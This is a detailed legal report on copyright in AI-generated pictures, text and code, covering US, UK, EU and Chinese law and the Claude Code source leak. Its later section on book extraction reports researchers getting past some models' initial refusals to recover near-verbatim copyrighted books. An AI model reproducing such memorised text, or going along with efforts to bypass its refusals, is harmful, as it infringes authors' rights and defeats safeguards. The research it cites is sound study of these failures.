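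Courts can disagree with the Office about copyright. A certificate creates a presumption that the copyright is valid, but the other side can rebut it. An applicant whom the Office turns down can still sue for infringement if it notifies the Office, and the judge then decides whether a copyright exists. Some people also think the Office is too strict. Mondaq's *Dr. Thaler Is Right in Part* calls its policy an overcorrection. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the Hollywood studios, complained in 2023 that the Office's definition of generative AI was so broad that it could cover tools film-makers have used for years.

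### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

Allen's lawsuit, unlike Thaler's, raises the question of whether enough prompting makes a person an author. He told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four pictures each time. He picked one, asked for variations, chose the version he wanted, touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it.

Allen argues that the law requires very little creativity and that he supplied far more by choosing the scene, tone, colours and composition and refining them over hundreds of attempts. In 1884 the Supreme Court held in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* that a photographer could be the author of a portrait, even though a camera had made the image. Allen also argues that chance does not rule out authorship, since photographers often capture things they did not plan. An old appeals decision about engravings suggests that an artist whose hand slips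 at a clap of thunder may adopt the accident as his own.

The government replies in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Allen supplied ideas and then approved a result. A collector who describes the painting she wants and rejects several attempts before accepting one does not become the painter. The photographer in *Sarony* posed his subject, chose the costume and arranged the light, so the features that made the picture original were his. The thunderclap passage concerns an artist's own accident and does not let anyone adopt expression that came from elsewhere. Effort doesn't count either, because the Supreme Court held in 1991 that copyright rewards originality, not hard work.

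The government's best evidence is Midjourney's behaviour. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. If the same words lead to widely different pictures, the words do not determine what any one picture looks like. According to Midjourney's own guide, asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. Nothing in the record suggested that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last, so on this view each of his 624 prompts was a separate random draw.

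The precedents the government cites cover more than pictures. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), the Ninth Circuit held that a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do and how it should sort data was not an author of the program. In another case, a man who had a printer assemble his maps could be the author, because he had directed the work in detail and the printer had only carried it out. Together, these cases draw the line between describing a result and dictating it. Someone who dictates a letter to speech-recognition software is plainly the letter's author, and someone who asks a chatbot for a polite refusal is plainly not the author of the wording, but much office work with AI falls between these two examples.

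The government's case is weakest on whether selecting an image can count as authorship. A street photographer does not arrange the scene, but she can take hundreds of frames, keep one, and own the copyright in it. The government can answer that she chose the angle, moment and framing of each shot, and that her copyright does not extend to the buildings. But choosing well from hundreds of pictures is also somewhat creative, and the Copyright Office already accepts that selection can count when a person combines several AI pictures. It is not obvious why choosing a single picture should count for nothing. Allen concedes, however, that picking a shell on a beach does not make a person the owner of that shell.

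Allen's case is an awkward test for other reasons. He refused to show the Copyright Office his prompts, comparing it to explaining a magic trick, so nobody can check how closely the picture follows them. He also rejected a narrower registration that the Office says it would probably have granted, and a judge could rule against him on that ground without deciding whether prompts can earn copyright. The Office also notes that the case does not concern newer models that let people edit a picture step by step in plain English, so even a clear win for the government would not settle whether pictures made that way can be copyrighted.

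Both sides have asked Judge William Martinez in Colorado to decide without a trial. Allen filed his motion on 25 August 2025, and Professor Edward Lee filed a supporting brief on 3 September (Artificial Inventor Project, *Allen v Perlmutter*). The government filed its own motion in January 2026. Allen's present lawyer also represents Thaler (Law360, *Allen v. Perlmutter*). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. If Allen wins, the court would probably order the Copyright Office to reconsider his application. An appeal would go to the Tenth Circuit, which *Thaler* does not bind.

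### What a provider's ownership clause transfers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both provide that the customer owns the output, and both assign to the customer the provider's right, title and interest in it, "if any". The provider usually has nothing to assign, although many business customers believe the contract makes them owners of the output.

The trial court in *Thaler* explained why. Thaler argued that he owned the picture as the machine's employer. As Millett recounts, the court answered that the picture was never eligible for copyright, so the machine had no copyright to transfer, whatever its relationship to Thaler. The same reasoning applies to a provider, because its model is not an author and its staff did not write the customer's brochure. Two companies cannot create a copyright by agreeing that one exists, because a copyright also binds people outside the agreement.

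The clause is still worth having because it stops the provider from claiming the output and lets the customer use it without permission. But it does not make the output exclusive. OpenAI warns that other users may receive similar output, and its assignment does not cover what they receive. If two insurers each asked for a friendly cartoon umbrella, they could get nearly the same one, and neither could object to the other using its version.

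The same gap appears when the insurer buys work from others. Suppose it pays a design agency for a logo, and the agency generates the logo from a prompt and signs over "all rights". The insurer receives only the rights in what the agency's designers did themselves. It should ask the agency how it made the logo and have it keep the drafts. Trade mark law can fill much of the gap, because it protects a sign that identifies a business, regardless of who drew it. When the insurer is the seller, its promise that it owns the copyright in everything it delivers may be false from the day it signs if a model wrote a third of the work.

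Contracts can partly replace a missing copyright. A licence can forbid a customer to copy software, whoever or whatever wrote it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) the Seventh Circuit enforced such a licence over a database of telephone listings that the court assumed copyright did not cover. Other courts are less willing. In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a contract claim by the lyrics website Genius against Google, holding that federal copyright law overrode it because it was in substance a copyright claim.

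### The UK, the EU and China

UK copyright law covers computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that have no human author. Section 9(3) of the 1988 copyright act treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author, and the copyright lasts 50 years. Ireland has a similar rule. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), published by the FSFE, a European free-software foundation, describes the two countries as outliers.

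The British rule may not favour users, because the person who made the arrangements could be either the user who wrote the prompt or the provider that built the model. In 2006 an English judge held that the author of the screens in a pool video game was the programmer, not the player, which does not help users much. A provider's assignment clause could therefore matter in Britain. If a court decided that the provider made the arrangements, the clause would transfer an actual copyright to the customer.

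A second difficulty is originality. English courts now ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, a test that is hard to meet when the statute assumes there is no human author. The UK government began consulting on the rule in December 2024 and said it would favour repeal unless someone showed that the rule was beneficial. Its March 2026 report on copyright and AI reportedly proposed to remove protection for works with no human author but keep it for works people make with AI's help. Only Parliament can make that change. Until it does, a British company can plead section 9(3), but it would be unwise to base a business's valuation on it.

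EU law has no equivalent rule. The EU's Court of Justice asks whether the work is the author's own intellectual creation, reflecting free and creative choices. According to International Policy Digest, protection under this case law depends entirely on a human engaging in creative acts. Using a machine does not rule out protection. In 2011 the court held that a portrait photograph could qualify because the photographer chooses the background, pose and lighting, and later the print. That reasoning is close to *Sarony*. The EU has no copyright register, so the question comes up only when somebody sues.

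National courts that have ruled on the question have mostly refused protection. In 2023 a Prague court rejected a claim over a picture the claimant had made by asking the image generator DALL-E for two parties signing a contract with only their hands visible. He had no evidence beyond his own word that he was the author, and the court doubted that such a prompt was more than an idea. In February 2026 the Munich Local Court refused protection to three logos made by prompting, though it accepted that prompts could in principle shape an output enough to make it the user's own work. Italian law has been somewhat more favourable to protection. Italy's highest court held in 2023 that an artist who used software to create a picture of a flower did not lose copyright for that reason alone, and a 2025 law protects works that people make with AI if they result from the author's intellectual effort.

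China's courts have gone furthest in protecting what users generate. TechnoLlama's *What's going on with AI copyright authorship* counted four Chinese decisions by February 2025, two of them from before the generative AI boom. In one of the earlier two, the Beijing Internet Court stressed the human contribution to a report that software had partly generated. In the other, a Shenzhen court protected a stock market article from Tencent's writing software because Tencent's staff had chosen the data and the templates.

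*Li v. Liu*, a November 2023 decision that Guadamuz covered when it appeared, drew attention abroad. Li had generated a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, and Liu used it without permission to illustrate a poem. The Beijing Internet Court accepted an argument very close to Allen's and held that Li was the author. He had picked the prompts, set the parameters and adjusted both until the picture matched what he wanted, and the court treated those choices as intellectual input and personal expression. It awarded him 500 yuan.

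Later Chinese rulings have been more demanding. A court in Zhangjiagang refused protection to pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the claimant had entered simple prompts and could not show how she had developed the results. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim over a picture of a cat-themed pendant because the claimant had kept no record of the process and offered a reconstruction made afterwards. Writing prompts therefore does not by itself create copyright in China, and a claimant has to prove which choices he made, with evidence from the time he made them.

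Keirsey's recording persuaded the US Copyright Office for much the same reason, and the Prague claimant lost for lack of similar evidence. A company that might want to enforce rights in a picture or a text should therefore keep the prompts, the rejected versions and the edits. This conflicts with the advice to store as little as possible, and the simplest way to reconcile the two is to keep these records only for a short list of works worth protecting.

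Output protected by copyright in one country may not be protected in another, because a court generally applies the law of the place where the copying happened to decide whether a copyright exists. Li can therefore own the copyright in the picture in Beijing even though anyone may copy it in New York.

### Is "AI output has no copyright" true?

Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, argues that the popular belief that nobody owns AI output is less well founded than people suppose. Internet users now say they will copy AI videos and songs because nobody owns them. He traces the belief to the American decisions in *Zarya*, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* and *Thaler*. The stakes are highest in software. Google has reported that AI generates 75% of its new code, and OpenAI puts its own share at about 80%. If none of that code had copyright, he writes, one of the most profitable industries in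 the world would now be in the public domain. Either that is the case, or the law must adapt, or existing law can already deal with the problem.

Guadamuz is largely right on the law. *Thaler* concerned a machine that worked alone, and in *Zarya* the author kept a registration. Section 9(3) is still in force, and the court in *Li v. Liu* protected a picture that the US Copyright Office would have refused to register. Guadamuz has long taken the broader view that AI output can have copyright. In a submission to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, he argued that rules on computer-generated works already cover AI output, and that courts should ask whether a work is original without first looking for an author.

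The argument from software is weaker. A legal conclusion can be right even if it is inconvenient for a rich industry. The industry would also lose less than he implies, because software companies rely heavily on secrecy, contracts and running programs on their own servers, where rivals never get a copy. The percentages are weak evidence for or against human authorship. They count lines that a model produced, but a line that an engineer specified closely and then rewrote is in a different legal position from one she never read.

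Raw AI output generally gets no copyright protection outside the United States either. Courts in Prague and Munich reached similar conclusions to the US Copyright Office, the UK government wants to end its exception, and Chinese courts reject claimants who cannot document their choices. Guadamuz himself wrote in March that there is an emerging consensus that works with meaningful human input are protected and purely AI-generated works are not. He doubted that his own AI pictures of llamas would qualify.

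In the United States, and probably in most of Europe, nobody owns the copyright in AI output when a person just types a request and uses what comes back. This does not apply to all AI output, and relying on it to copy someone else's work is dangerous, because nobody can tell from the finished work how much of it a person made. A character in an AI video may have begun as a hand drawing, and the drawing has copyright however the animation was produced. If the insurer's marketing team copies an illustration from a competitor's brochure because it looks generated, the team is guessing how it was made, and the competitor may have kept sketches showing that a person drew it.

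## What rights does a company have in code written by AI?

The human authorship rule applies to software as it does to pictures, but companies have more to lose with software because many of them sell their code or run their business on it. Copyright also protects less of a program than most owners assume, even when people wrote every line. To work out what its copyright covers, a company has to exclude the parts that copyright never protects, and then the parts that a model wrote.

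### What copyright protects in a program

US law treats a program as a literary work, so copying its text infringes copyright just as copying a novel does. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Computer Programs*, a guide for applicants, protection does not extend to a program's algorithms, functions, logic, formatting or system design. A rival of the insurer is therefore free to calculate premiums by the same method.

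Disputes are harder to resolve when someone copies a program's structure but not its lines of code. The leading case is *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). A programmer who had moved from Computer Associates to Altai used his old employer's code in one of Altai's programs. When Altai's managers found out, they had other programmers rewrite the affected part without seeing that code. On appeal, Altai did not contest its liability for the first version, and the Second Circuit held that the rewritten version did not infringe.

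The court used a method that other US courts have since adopted with variations. It divided the program into levels, from individual instructions up to its overall purpose. At each level it filtered out anything in the public domain and anything dictated by efficiency or by outside constraints, such as the hardware, the need to work with other programs, and ordinary programming practice. Then it compared what remained with the defendant's program. This filtering removes most of the structure of an ordinary business program.

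*Google v. Oracle* (2021) weakened the protection of some literal text as well. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of the Java programming platform so that programmers could write Android apps with commands they already knew. These lines named and organised ready-made functions, and Google wrote its own code to carry the functions out. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that copyright covered the lines. It held by six votes to two that the copying was fair use, a US exception that allows some unlicensed copying. One reason was that such lines are further from the core of copyright than most code. If a rival copied the names of the insurer's functions so that brokers' systems kept working after brokers switched to the rival, it could cite this decision.

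Similarly, the EU's Court of Justice held in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012) that the EU's rules on software copyright protect neither what a program does nor the programming language it uses.

### What people still contribute

Guadamuz notes that in early 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put AI's share of the code in the company's repositories at 20–30%. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25% in 2024 to 75% in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey in which developers estimated that AI had generated or assisted 42% of code. These figures measure different things, since some count all code and others only new code, and "assisted" covers much more than "generated". Google's two figures are the best evidence of the trend.

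A programmer who writes code by hand supplies both the design and the text, and copyright protects mainly the text. When she directs a coding agent instead, she supplies the objective, the features and the overall design, and the model writes the text. Her contribution may be more valuable than the model's, but it consists largely of things that copyright doesn't protect in any program.

Human authorship is only one requirement for copyright, and under *Altai* a court would filter out a purely functional architecture no matter who devised it. Some advice to companies overlooks this, though it may be right that a person authored the material. Evren, who writes the newsletter *Legal Layer*, counts choosing the architecture among the decisions that show human authorship. The Bloomberg Law article, by the lawyer Michael Justus, suggests that design documents may be a company's most valuable material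 to protect.

A written specification is itself a literary work, and a company can register flow charts and other documentation together with the program. Copyright in the specification stops a rival from copying the document, but it normally does not cover the code that a model generated from it, just as writing a prompt normally does not make someone the author of the output.

A company has a stronger copyright claim when a person's own work remains visible in the AI's output. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) describes a flowered mask that Kris Kashtanova drew by hand and had an image generator turn into a realistic picture. The Office registered the parts of the drawing that were "clearly perceptible" in the result. It refused to register a photograph that an app had repainted in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the output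 did not clearly show the applicant's own work.

By the same reasoning, an engineer who writes detailed pseudocode (a program sketched in half-formal English) and has a model convert it line by line would have a fair claim that her expression survives in the code. So would a company that has a model translate its own hand-written program into a newer language. Apple told the Copyright Office that programmers already used automated tools to restructure and translate code, and the Office agrees that assistive uses of AI do not reduce protection.

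An engineer owns her edits to generated code only if they are creative enough for copyright protection, and correcting a formula or renaming a few variables rarely will be. Under its guide, the Copyright Office refuses to register new versions of a program that contain only minor changes or changes that the hardware required.

Justus argues that someone who writes no code at all might still own the selection and arrangement of many generated blocks by connecting them in an unusual way. Two or three blocks probably would not be enough, and neither would a standard arrangement. This protection is thin, and a court might also find that the arrangement was merely the efficient one.

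These are all predictions. According to Evren, no court had applied the human authorship rule to code from an AI tool by spring 2026, and there was no sign of such a ruling by early December. The closest appeals decision is the Ninth Circuit's on GitHub Copilot, which Fenwick's *Nothing to Remove* discusses, but it concerned missing copyright notices, not ownership.

### What a registration certificate proves

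Registering a copyright in the US allows a company to sue for infringement, and timely registration also makes it eligible for statutory damages and legal fees. Under guidance from the U.S. Copyright Office (2023), the applicant describes the human contribution in one field of the form and disclaims the AI-generated material in another.

Large software companies already exclude AI-written code when they register programs for copyright. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *U.S. Copyright Office allows registration of computer programs* (2025) lists ten registrations with such exclusions, including three for Adobe products and one for an IBM coding assistant. Adobe's entries give GitHub Copilot as the source of the excluded code. None of the ten registrations shows which parts a person wrote, and one excludes only "some code generated by artificial intelligence".

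According to an article on JD Supra, a site that republishes lawyers' writing, an applicant for copyright registration can enter "computer program" as both the new material and the excluded material. Applicants did this long before AI, because nearly all software mixes new code with older versions and open-source components.

The applicant's deposit copy doesn't settle the matter either. For a long program, the Copyright Office ordinarily takes the first 25 and last 25 pages of source code. At 50 lines a page, a 500,000-line program would fill 10,000 pages, so the Office would see 0.5 per cent of it. The insurer's 2,000 lines would fill about 40 pages. If it told the Office that they contained trade secrets, it could deposit all 40 and black out less than half, or deposit the first and last ten pages unredacted, so it would have to decide how much of its pricing code to put on file.

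A registration certificate therefore shows that the Copyright Office accepted a claim to some human authorship in the program. To win in court, the company must still show that a rival copied the parts that people wrote. Each registration also covers only the new material in one version, so a product that changes every day will soon contain code that the registration doesn't cover.

Companies that registered programs without mentioning AI can file a supplementary registration to correct the record. If they don't, the Copyright Office may cancel the original registration. A court can disregard a registration for a knowing omission only if the Office would have refused the application had it known about the AI-generated code. A registration for a program with a substantial human contribution could therefore survive, since the Office would probably have registered the program with a narrower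 claim. Relying on this would be unwise, since correcting the registration only takes paperwork.

### Records of who wrote what

Programmers already store their changes in a version-control system, which records the author and date of each change along with a short message. Evren recommends messages that record decisions, for example that the engineer rejected the assistant's way of storing data and rewrote the error handling herself. A message that only names the new feature does not show who wrote the code. Evren also suggests keeping prompt logs and design notes written before the code. Justus adds that a record of rejected suggestions may be as useful as a record of accepted ones.

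These records show that a person made decisions, but not that the decisions were expressive. For example, a note that the engineer chose a faster sorting method shows human judgement, but copyright does not protect the choice of a sorting method. The most useful evidence is the assistant's version of the code, the engineer's version and the difference between them. The makers of some tools claim to track which lines came from a person and which from a model, but Justus points out that nobody has yet tested these tools as evidence in a copyright case.

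The records can also weaken the company's claim to own the code. If the log shows a one-line request, five generated files and a click on "accept", the rival's lawyers can use it to argue that a person wrote little or none of the code. A company that keeps careful records will probably find that it owns less than it thought.

### The insurer's 2,000 lines

Suppose the insurer's records show that its engineer accepted 1,400 of the module's 2,000 lines unchanged, substantially edited 400 and wrote 200 by hand. The table shows the likely position under US law if a rival lawfully obtained the source code.

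| Part of the module | What the insurer probably owns | What the rival could copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 lines accepted unchanged | Nothing, except lines carried over from the old module | The rest, word for word |
| 400 lines substantially edited | The engineer's original changes | The generated text beneath them, if the rival could tell it apart |
| 200 lines written by hand | The text, apart from functional and standard passages | The method, in its own words |
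| The arrangement of the whole | Perhaps thin protection, if the arrangement is unusual | Any arrangement that efficiency or common practice dictates |

The rival can't tell which lines were generated and which were edited, because only the insurer's logs record that. If it copies the whole module, it will almost certainly copy something the insurer owns. To avoid this, it would have to rewrite at least 600 lines without knowing which ones. But once a lawsuit forced the insurer to identify its human contribution, the rival could replace those lines and keep the rest, which might take a day with an AI assistant. Copyright would therefore help the insurer more against a careless copier than against one with good lawyers.

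The insurer also still owns the expression in any lines of its old 400-line module, which predates the assistant, that reappear in the new one, even if the assistant retyped them. A simple comparison of the two files would find those lines. Companies that modernise old software are better placed in this respect than those that generate code from scratch, provided they keep the old version and can prove its date.

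In Britain the rule on computer-generated works might cover the 1,400 lines too, for as long as Parliament keeps it.

The insurer owns the human part because the engineer is its employee. An outside contractor ordinarily keeps the copyright unless a written agreement transfers it. Employment contracts often go further and claim anything that staff make with company-licensed tools. Evren describes a San Francisco developer whose employer claimed a fitness app he had built at home, arguing that his coding assistant had been able to see the company's files. Evren rightly rejects that argument, since a program does not copy a file merely because the file was open nearby. The story is anonymous, but the kind of clause involved is common enough for employees to check.

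### The publication of Claude Code's source

In March 2026 Anthropic, whose staff use AI for much of their programming, had to rely publicly on its copyright. On 31 March it released an update of Claude Code that contained an internal debugging file. The file led to a complete copy of the source, about 500,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed it, and within hours copies had spread across GitHub. Anthropic called the release "human error, not a security breach".

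Anthropic responded with a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This US law shields a website from liability for its users' uploads if it promptly removes the material when a copyright owner complains. The owner must state a good-faith belief that the material infringes, but no judge reviews the notice, and the owner does not have to prove it has a valid copyright. A user can send a counter-notice, and the site then restores the material unless the owner sues.

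GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, the online folders that hold a project's code. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) counts these as 8,100 notices, but PiunikaWeb (2026) explains the number better. One repository held the leaked code, and thousands of others were linked copies, called forks. GitHub disabled the whole network because it had more than 100 repositories and Anthropic had asserted that most of them infringed as much as the original.

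The takedown request also affected people who had only forked a repository that Anthropic had made public. One of them, the developer Theo, had no leaked code in his fork. The Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said this was unintentional, and Anthropic narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks. Jenkins notes that such overreach is not unique to Anthropic, since 2,661 notices affected 47,288 GitHub repositories in 2025.

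It is less clear whether Anthropic had a valid copyright to enforce. Jenkins cites a report that around 90% of Claude Code "is written with Claude Code". Evren adds that Claude Code's lead engineer had said AI wrote all of his recent contributions. If most of the code has no human author, most of it has no US copyright.

Even so, the notices against exact copies were probably justified. If people wrote a tenth of the 512,000 lines, that is about 50,000 lines, and a complete copy includes all of them. "Written with" also covers a range of practices, from accepting the model's output unchanged to rewriting it heavily. Anthropic would have had a much harder time defending the leaked files one at a time. A developer who reposted a single file that the model had written unaided could have argued that Anthropic owned nothing in it, and the company would have needed records to show otherwise. No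 court has considered this question.

The notices did not stop the Korean developer Sigrid Jin from using OpenAI's Codex to rebuild the core of the program in Python overnight, under the name Claw-Code. Claw-Code collected 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub in a day and was still online at the end of April. Jenkins regards the rewrite as legally untested and doubts that it is original enough for copyright. If Jenkins is right, Jin may have as much trouble stopping copies of Claw-Code as Anthropic would have stopping copies of its own AI-generated files.

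### Secrecy, contracts and patents

The episode also shows the main weakness of trade secrecy as a substitute for copyright. Unlike copyright, a trade secret does not survive publication, and here one packaging mistake was enough to make the code public. US trade secret law gives the owner a claim against someone who uses a secret knowing that it got out by accident. That could have helped Anthropic against one competitor who downloaded the file in the first hour, but it helps little once thousands of people have a copy. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that Anthropic had exposed nearly 3,000 other files only days before, which an opponent would cite as evidence of poor safeguards.

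The leak revealed things that copyright would not have protected. Axios counted dozens of switches for features that Anthropic had built but not released, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away. Competitors could use these to infer Anthropic's product plans, and they were free to build the same features in their own code.

Secrecy still works well for code that never leaves the company. The insurer could keep the pricing module on its own servers, let brokers send in a driver's details, and return only the premium. Brokers would then have no copy to pass on, and it would matter much less that 1,400 lines lacked copyright. They could still submit thousands of invented drivers and work out the discounts from the premiums, so the insurer would want to limit queries. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* describes companies relying more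 on trade secrets in this way, while keeping people involved in their most valuable projects.

If the insurer has to ship the code, it depends on its licences with the brokers to protect it, and those licences do not bind a rival who finds the module on an abandoned laptop. Justus also warns that contracts often cap damages. In the EU, a licence cannot forbid a customer to decompile a program (reconstruct its source code) where that is necessary to make other software work with it.

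Buyers of software businesses expect the seller to promise that the company owns its code. Evren reports that acquirers and investors already ask about AI-written code before they close a deal. A seller that signs that promise without checking may have to return part of the price, even if nobody ever copies any of the code.

Patents fit AI-assisted programming better than copyright does in one respect, because they protect how something works, which is what the engineer still contributes. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) replaced its earlier guidance in November 2025. Its *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) applies the ordinary test to every invention and says only a natural person can be an inventor. That person must have conceived the invention, which a summary on Mondaq explains as having in mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working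 invention, so that only ordinary skill is needed to build it. An engineer who worked out a new method before she opened the assistant meets that test even if the model wrote every line.

Patent rights are less certain when the idea came from the model. The USPTO's 2024 guidance borrowed the factors that courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors, but the office now applies them only between humans, as the law firm Sterne Kessler explains. Another law firm's note on Mondaq suggests that insightful prompts, or recognising a valuable result among many, may now be enough to make the user an inventor. That would make the patent office much more lenient than the Copyright Office, which gives no credit for picking one output. The note's reading is optimistic, because recognising a good idea that someone or something else supplied may not be the same as conceiving it. A rival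 could challenge the patent on that ground, and the USPTO's guidance would not bind the court.

Patents also have drawbacks that rule them out for most code. The application normally becomes public after 18 months, which ends any secret in it. U.S. law requires an applicant to file within a year of first selling or disclosing the invention, and European law generally allows no such delay. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. A formula for car insurance premiums would be hard to patent under that decision. If the insurer did get a patent, though, it could enforce it against a rival that had devised the same method independently, which neither copyright nor trade secrecy allows.

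### Open-source projects

An open-source project usually gives up secrecy by publishing its code, so it depends on copyright more than the insurer does. If nobody owns the copyright in a file, anyone can copy it without permission, and the licence's conditions have no force under copyright law.

The lack of copyright in AI-written code matters little for projects with permissive licences but is serious for copyleft projects, because a company could take the unprotected files, improve them and sell the result without sharing its source. Some software firms make money by publishing a program under a copyleft licence and charging businesses that want to use it without the sharing condition. Those businesses have less reason to pay if nobody owns the code.

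After the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, Kühn (2026) tried to calm these fears in *No Serious Implications for FOSS from SCOTUS' Denial*, written for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends copyleft. Kühn calls the case "extremely limited in scope", which is correct, since Thaler claimed no human contribution and open-source programmers usually make one. But the fears for copyleft have a firmer basis in the Copyright Office's view that prompts alone are not authorship, which the Office would apply to code that a maintainer generated and merged unchanged.

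Age gives established projects some protection. If volunteers wrote a program by hand over twenty years and AI-generated code was added later, a company that wanted to copy only the uncopyrighted parts would have to separate them from the rest, and those parts would seldom run on their own. New projects that AI agents wrote almost entirely are much more exposed. Some projects ask contributors to label AI-generated changes so that reviewers can check them more carefully, but the labels also show would-be copiers which files are most likely to be free of copyright.

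## When does AI output infringe someone else's copyright?

Suppose the insurer's marketing team generates the drawings for a customer handbook, and one of them closely follows an illustrator's published work. The illustrator can sue the insurer, even if the insurer owns no copyright in the drawings. Like any copyright owner, she has to prove that she owns a valid copyright and that the drawing copies original expression from her work.

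### What the owner has to prove

A claim that looks strong can still fail the validity requirement. If the illustrator made her drawing by typing a prompt, she probably has no US copyright to enforce. Copyright also expires, so anyone may publish a generated copy of *Frankenstein*.

How a copyright owner proves copying depends on how the work reached the output. An employee may have uploaded a competitor's brochure and asked for something similar, and then the prompt log is proof of copying. The AI assistant may have fetched the work from the web while answering, which can also leave a record. Or the model may have learned the work in training, in which case the company using the model won't know that it did.

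In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein, who hears the New York cases against OpenAI, ruled on a complaint by authors including the novelist George R.R. Martin that ChatGPT could summarise their books and outline sequels to them. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Stein held that the authors had adequately alleged copying, because they said that OpenAI had access to their books and that ChatGPT based its outputs on them. The authors still have to prove these allegations, which a judge assumes are true at that early stage. A company sued over the same output because it deployed ChatGPT would find the allegations harder to rebut than OpenAI does, since it does not know what the training data contained.

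Infringement also requires the two works to be substantially similar, but the law sets no minimum number of copied words. New York courts often filter out unprotected material before comparing two works, much as the *Altai* court did with software. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reports that Stein would have reached the same result under the ordinary test. ChatGPT's summary of Martin's *A Game of Thrones* left out much of the detail, but it condensed the setting, plot and characters that Martin had invented. A text can therefore infringe without repeating any of the original's sentences.

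OpenAI had compared these outputs to summaries of news articles, which Judge Stein had treated differently. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that in April 2025 he permanently dismissed the claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a news publisher, that ChatGPT's summaries were unlawful abridgments. He reasoned that two works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas.

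Under these two rulings, an assistant that summarizes the trade press in its own words carries little copyright risk, while a marketing campaign that retells a popular novel carries considerable risk. Piracy Monitor's *Authors Guild et al* quotes Stein's statement that he was expressing no view on whether the summaries of the novelists' books might be fair use.

Pictures can infringe in a similar way, because US copyright protects a sufficiently distinctive character as well as individual drawings of it. Disney and Universal's lawsuit against Midjourney relies on generated pictures of their characters. A marketer who asks for a small yellow creature with goggles and dungarees, without naming any film, might receive a picture of one of Universal's Minions that doesn't match any existing drawing.

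### How readily models reproduce books

The best evidence on commercial models comes from *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). In August and September 2025, the researchers tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them still under US copyright, from four models. They gave each model only a short passage from the start of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Two models continued the text immediately, and the other two did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

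The researchers counted only near-verbatim passages that matched at least 100 words of the book in the same order. The table shows their results for the first *Harry Potter* novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Refused at first | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No | $2.44 |
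| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, because they ran each one with different settings. They also tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue it, which supports their conclusion that the recovered text came from training.

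The *Harry Potter* results are not typical. Most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, and the researchers had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised. But a small share of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 reproduced none of that novel by the researchers' measure, but it wrote new scenes with the same characters and events, which resemble the outputs that Stein thought could infringe.

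All four models now have successors. The providers learned of the method in September 2025, but it still worked on some of the systems three months later. The experiment shows that safeguards in commercial products can fail, but it does not show how often employees receive protected text in response to ordinary requests.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned three leading models on one author's books, then gave them plot summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning and asked for the full passages. It tested 81 books and reported that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a single book.

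Cooper argues that their method cannot support that figure. It counted any match of five consecutive words, such as "two cups on the table". The researchers also generated 100 versions of each passage, so they searched about 100 times as much text as the book contains. The plot summaries came from the book and sometimes contained its phrases. Cooper accepts that some matches ran to hundreds of words and were real extraction, and he finds it plausible that fine-tuning exposes much more memorised text than anyone has yet found. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents should therefore test the resulting model rather than assume that the provider's safeguards still work.

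The New York lawsuits have produced evidence about ordinary use. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the news publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim reproductions, about one in 833,000. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found lower rates and that the longest passages were 29 and 43 words. In another test, OpenAI's expert entered prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no reproduction in more than 68,000 outputs.

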